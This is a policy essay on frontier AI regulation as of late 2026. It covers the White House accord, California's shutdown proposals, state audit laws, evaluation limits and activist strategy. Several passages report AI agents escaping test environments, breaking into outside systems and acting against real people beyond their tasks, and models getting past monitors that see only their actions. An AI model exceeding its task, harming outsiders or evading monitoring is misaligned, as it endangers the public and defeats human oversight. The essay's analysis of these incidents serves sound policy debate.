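AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, after the July break-ins. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company would face embarrassment rather than a fine for missing one.

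### California returns to the shutdown power

California also passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws are binding, but the governor's office describes them as rules for assessors and does not mention any requirement for developers to hire one.

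On 18 November Newsom's administration proposed to go much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises four main recommendations:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent experts would have to test models during training, development and use.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
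- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. But the governor who vetoed SB 1047 was now proposing a stronger version of its most disputed provision, which required companies to be able to shut down a model. The new plan would let the state order them to do it.

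One reason given in the announcement was dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Newsom also used the announcement to attack Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, so he had a political reason to act as well. The timing partly supports the official explanation, since the incidents came after he accepted a mild law in 2025 and before he proposed a strict one.

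### Who moved each rule?

The influences in this table are judgements based on the dates and on what officials and companies did.

| Date | Measure | Status | Probable main influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding | Officials and experts, after ChatGPT |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 in California | Vetoed | Company opposition |
| September 2025 | SB 53 in California | Binding | Expert advocates, on terms companies could accept |
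| December 2025 | RAISE Act in New York | Binding | Legislators and advocates, then company opposition |
| June 2026 | Federal early-access scheme | Voluntary | The abilities of Mythos |
| July 2026 | Illinois audit law | Binding | Advocates and earlier state laws |
| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 in California | Binding | Unclear |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary | Probably the break-ins and company preferences |
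| November 2026 | California's new proposals | Not yet law | The break-ins and expert advisers |

Expert advocates outside government and industry are a narrow form of public pressure, closer to Nader's early work than to the freeze marches. They supplied most of the ideas in the state laws, and the companies had much influence over which ideas survived. California would probably have passed something like SB 53 even without wider public concern, because the bill's sponsor was working on the subject before the backlash grew and companies already followed much of what the bill required. Public hostility may have made it easier for legislators to vote yes, though there is little direct evidence of this from the officials involved.

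The break-ins more plausibly led to the proposals of November 2026, but they cannot have caused the audit duty in Illinois, because legislators had approved it by June, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### What has changed since June 2026?

CSIS's analysis ended in June 2026, and later events have not yet overturned its main finding. The Illinois audit law was stricter than earlier laws, but by December six large companies had promised the White House to hire outside auditors too. Auditing was becoming normal industry practice, so a law that requires it is now consistent with that finding. No American government has yet enacted a shutdown power or a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

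The range of proposals under serious discussion has widened much more than the law has changed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It borrowed the main duties in the state laws but would have preempted state rules on AI development for three years. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a separate House bill based on the draft followed in July, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

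In September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Later that month, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) urged Trump to seek common testing and incident reporting with China during his meeting with President Xi Jinping.

On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they cited the July break-in as evidence that Congress needed to understand the risks better. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint congressional committee modelled on the one created for atomic energy in 1946.

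Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubts that Congress will act against an industry that funds campaigns, saying it will never "bite the hand that feeds it". That funding had poor results in 2026, which may reduce its influence on members.

A federal law could also leave the public with less protection than the states now plan. If Congress copied SB 53's disclosure requirements and preempted state rules on AI development, California might be unable to adopt the safety standards and shutdown power it proposed in November.

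## Which of those conditions hold for frontier AI?

As of December 2026, conditions are much more favourable for rules that make AI companies disclose their precautions and accept audits than for rules that limit which models they may build. The table shows how far the eight conditions used for the historical episodes hold for each kind of rule.

| Condition | Disclosure and audits | A halt or cap on development |
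|---|---|---|
| Victims | Partly | No |
| Remedy | Yes | Partly |
| Allies | Yes | Partly |
| Experts | Yes | Partly |
| Industry | Yes | Partly |
| Venue | Yes | Partly |
| Low cost | Yes | No |
| Machinery | Partly | Partly |

### Harm without identifiable victims

As in the July break-ins, AI agents acted against real targets during a hacking test at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff gave the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its work around the end of September.

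Still, it is hard to name anyone these incidents seriously hurt. In June 2025 Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* said that AI had not yet had a trigger event like the Chernobyl disaster. The break-ins came closer to one, but the gravest feared harms, such as a mass-casualty attack or a permanent loss of human control, have not happened. Narrower uses of AI do have identifiable victims, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. His case supports limits on police use of that technology, but those limits would not make a frontier model safer.

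Public alarm can also grow from harms that AI did not cause. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that outages affecting email, flights and banks in November increased worry about AI, although the Trump administration said the outages were not linked to one another. Mad cow disease similarly increased Europeans' worry about genetically modified crops.

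### Testing a seat belt and testing a model

The federal standard for seat-belt anchorages, the points where a belt attaches to the car, requires a lap-belt anchorage to withstand a 5,000-pound pull for ten seconds. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test and should get the same result.

No comparable test can show that an AI model is safe. One of the best-known measures of what models can do is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Longer tasks make the test more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates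 that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

The result also depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chooses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a law capped models by task length, a model could be far over the limit or well under it depending on the tasks used to test it.

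Monitoring a model in use has limits too. Developers typically have one AI model check the actions and written reasoning of another. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute also says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

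Giving outsiders more access helps only up to a point. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

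Good procedures are much easier to specify than a safe model. The institute's own repairs were tighter internet controls and live monitoring of dangerous tests, both concrete enough for a legislature to require. But official standards are at an early stage. An international network of government institutes finished its first guidance on evaluation only in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it hopes good practice will later inform formal standards, but that it is not trying to make anything compulsory.

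A legislature could therefore write a specific rule today about how companies work, but would struggle to write one about how safe a finished model must be. An AI company could challenge a limit based on current tests by arguing that the test is not objective enough, as Chrysler did with the passive restraint rule. Officials could more easily check whether companies comply with a cap on computing power, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

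### A friendlier Congress and a likely veto

AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres from January 2027, after a Republican-led Congress declined to restrict AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait for the 2028 presidential election. Campaigners can already support specific bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act.

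The president is a much less certain ally. Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. He welcomes this as a reason for Congress to pass something modest. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

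Trump's position resembles Reagan's in 1982 more than Johnson's in 1966. Johnson wanted a car safety law. Trump can offer voters his voluntary accord instead of a law, much as Reagan offered arms negotiations instead of a nuclear freeze.

Campaigners have had more powerful allies in the states, where governors have already signed binding laws. But Gavin Newsom, whose administration proposed letting California shut down AI models, leaves office in January 2027. His successor will have to decide whether to support the plan.

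### Experts agree about testing more than about timing

Specialists who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that outsiders should test it. California's expert group recommended outside testing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, calls for governments to be able to verify what companies say about their own precautions. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he welcomed METR's broader tests and called for much more work on them.

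The main disagreement is about how soon AI might become much more powerful. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

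If better methods and more computing power each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and estimates roughly ten times, with a wide margin of error. If faster progress speeds up further progress, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

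Outsiders cannot fully check the first step because METR's reasons for crediting AI with the faster pace are redacted. Naam reaches the opposite conclusion, saying that companies' internal data show models improving at real research work far more slowly than the forecasts imply. Both could be partly right, since models improve fastest on tasks that a computer can grade.

If Cotra is right, legislators who wait for better evidence could act too late, which strengthens the case for a limit now. If Naam is right, they have more time to let disclosure laws produce that evidence. Injury researchers were much less divided about car interiors in 1966.

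### What a divided industry can deliver

AI companies are split over regulation, and Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future are funding opposite sides in elections. Newsweek reports that the industry overall is "increasingly getting on board" with regulation. The split could make a law easier to pass, because legislators can cite one company's support when another calls a rule unworkable. Companies facing different rules in many states also have a reason to accept stronger federal duties in exchange for a single standard, as food and chemical companies did in 1996.

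The opposing argument is that companies that help write a law can also weaken it. They hold much of the technical expertise, so officials depend on them for information. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says the lesson of the oil industry's record on climate change is that campaigners should not trust industry or let it set the narrative. Large companies can also absorb compliance costs that would burden a start-up, so their support for regulation may partly reflect commercial interest.

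The history of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports this concern. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, recounts that an early version covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the bill's computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade groups objected. The clause would have partly closed the gap that Newsom later cited as his reason for the veto.

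A divided industry therefore makes some law more likely, but not necessarily a strict one. It does least to make a halt likely, because even the companies that favour regulation would lose a large part of their business.

### States, courts and permits

When Congress refuses to set a rule, campaigners can seek one elsewhere. State legislatures have passed laws, nonprofits have sued, and towns can refuse permits for data centres. Each route has limits. For example, a town cannot decide how a company tests its models, and the nonprofits' lawsuit relies on a general business law rather than a statute written for AI.

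Congress could also close the most useful of these venues, the states. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the policy analyst Adam Thierer argue in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Congress should stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. They count more than 1,500 state AI proposals and fear many conflicting requirements. Their concern is reasonable, but the frontier laws in California and New York are quite similar, and most of the proposals deal with other subjects.

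If Congress preempted only state rules on AI development, local control over land, water and electricity would probably survive. Residents could still keep a data centre out but could not make the models it runs any safer, much as California could block new nuclear reactors but not regulate their safety after the 1983 Supreme Court ruling.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the mixture of state laws in place but make a federal standard more likely. The states therefore remain an open venue for public pressure for now. That venue has produced disclosure and audit rules, but no state has yet enacted a law that allows it to stop development.

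### How much would China gain?

Opponents of AI rules argue that restraint would weaken the United States against China, much as Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would weaken it against the Soviet Union. Frazier and Thierer describe an "AI Cold War" and warn that China could get ahead simply by giving its companies more consistent rules.

How much this argument matters for a given rule depends on the size of the American lead. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese ones kept their pace, the lead on these tasks could largely disappear, though Chinese developers might slow down without newer American models to learn from.

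Reporting a serious incident within 15 days or hiring an auditor delays a developer by far less than six months. A rule on models sold in the United States could also cover foreign sellers, as the car standards did. The strategic objection is therefore a weak argument against disclosure, though it remains a strong one against a halt by one country.

A joint halt would also be hard to verify, as the freeze would have been. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not which model it is training. Inspectors would probably need access to the site or its computers, much as they would have needed access to Soviet weapons factories.

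### What would keep a law working?

Existing AI laws contain some of the mechanisms that kept earlier safety rules in force after public attention faded. California and New York set deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois requires outside audits. New York has an oversight office within its financial regulator, and the European Commission has a permanent AI Office to enforce the EU's rules.

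The largest gap is the lack of citizen suits. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue. New York's law gives the public no right to sue either. If state officials neglected their duties, campaigners would have no obvious equivalent of the lawsuits that forced the government to review DDT.

Expert bodies without legal powers are also vulnerable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judges the AI Security Institute highly effective but notes that it cannot compel a company to share a model. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, and the paper says this arrangement has come under threat. Executive orders can be revoked even faster. President Biden's order of October 2023 included transparency requirements for AI developers, and President Trump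 rescinded it after returning to office.

### Can a rule keep up?

The speed of technical change is a greater problem for AI rules than it was in any of the earlier episodes. The 1966 car act was one of the fastest successes, yet its first standards took effect almost 16 months after Johnson signed it. Cars changed too little in that time to make the standards obsolete. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete, known as their time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 20-fold in 16 months.

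SB 1047 would have become outdated quickly because it covered only models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. According to an estimate cited in *Boiler Wrecks*, the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Starting in 2027, officials could have changed the computing threshold, but they could not have lowered the cost threshold. The law would have stopped covering increasingly powerful models as they became cheaper to train.

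Legislators can reduce this problem by letting officials update a rule. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though the legislature still has to adopt them. Singer and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Fast progress may also help campaigners by producing new incidents before people forget the last one.

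The other difference is that AI models can be copied. In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration recovered almost all the poisonous elixir on the market, and a manufacturer can recall a defective car. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can retrieve every copy. Recombinant DNA is the nearest parallel, because the technique spread through published research and bacteria multiply by themselves. Scientists still needed a laboratory to use it, though, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a downloaded model.

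Development can also move abroad. A company that leaves California to avoid a safety rule can still serve Californians over the internet. The state can regulate a company that sells to its residents, but it has much less control over an AI model they download for free from another country.

The fact that models can be copied is a weaker objection to rules that apply before release. Only a few companies can currently afford to train the most capable models, and they need large data centres to do it. Regulators therefore have the most control while a model is still inside the company. Falling costs will make that control harder to maintain, because more developers will be able to reach any given level of ability.

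### Would a mass movement help?

Most AI safety advocacy has come from experts working inside companies, governments and research institutes. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, found that this approach is slow and doesn't draw on public energy. Its researchers argue that social movements suit AI because the technology changes fast and affects people in many ways, and because governments may need outside pressure to act as cautiously as the public wants. The writer Erik Hoel recommended in 2023 that campaigners copy climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

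Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says it helps when groups use different tactics towards a shared goal, and that even unpopular protesters can help moderate ones. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and annoyed the public, but Social Change Lab's research credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate organisations won policy changes. This account covers one campaign and comes from researchers sympathetic to protest, so it does not show how often the tactic works.

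The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks a popular AI safety movement would backfire. He expects simplistic messages to dominate it and lead to unworkable proposals, and he fears that reasonable organisations would lose credibility by association with protesters who seem like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, worries that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

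An experiment by Social Change Lab partly supports the concern about aims. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage mobilised people most. On a scale that sets its effect at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But a movement focused on environmental damage might win limits on data centres and leave the models unchanged, as most of the November ballot measures did.

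In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. A coalition could therefore include people with either concern, although they would still have to agree on what to ask for.

Polarisation may be the greater danger in the United States. De Simone wants PauseAI US to remain bipartisan because he has seen climate change become a partisan issue. If AI became one too, Democrats could pass bills in 2027 but would struggle to find the Republican votes to override a veto. Violence would make polarisation worse. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after a threat that authorities attributed to an activist. PauseAI and Stop AI, the group the activist reportedly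 belonged to, both condemned violence.

Leicht's warning applies most strongly to a movement that chooses its demands after it has gathered a crowd. By late 2026 campaigners already had detailed bills and state proposals to support, which reduces that risk. They mostly lacked salience, since very few voters named AI as the reason for their vote. Large campaigns are better at raising salience than at drafting rules.

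Frazier and Thierer object to safety campaigns more generally, because delay can also kill people. They blame safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers for helping to defeat two federal bills on driverless cars in 2017, and note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. The bills could have prevented only a small share, because companies had few driverless cars ready for public roads in those years. But their point about delay still applies to AI, because a halt could delay medicines or other inventions that would save people whom no campaign can identify.
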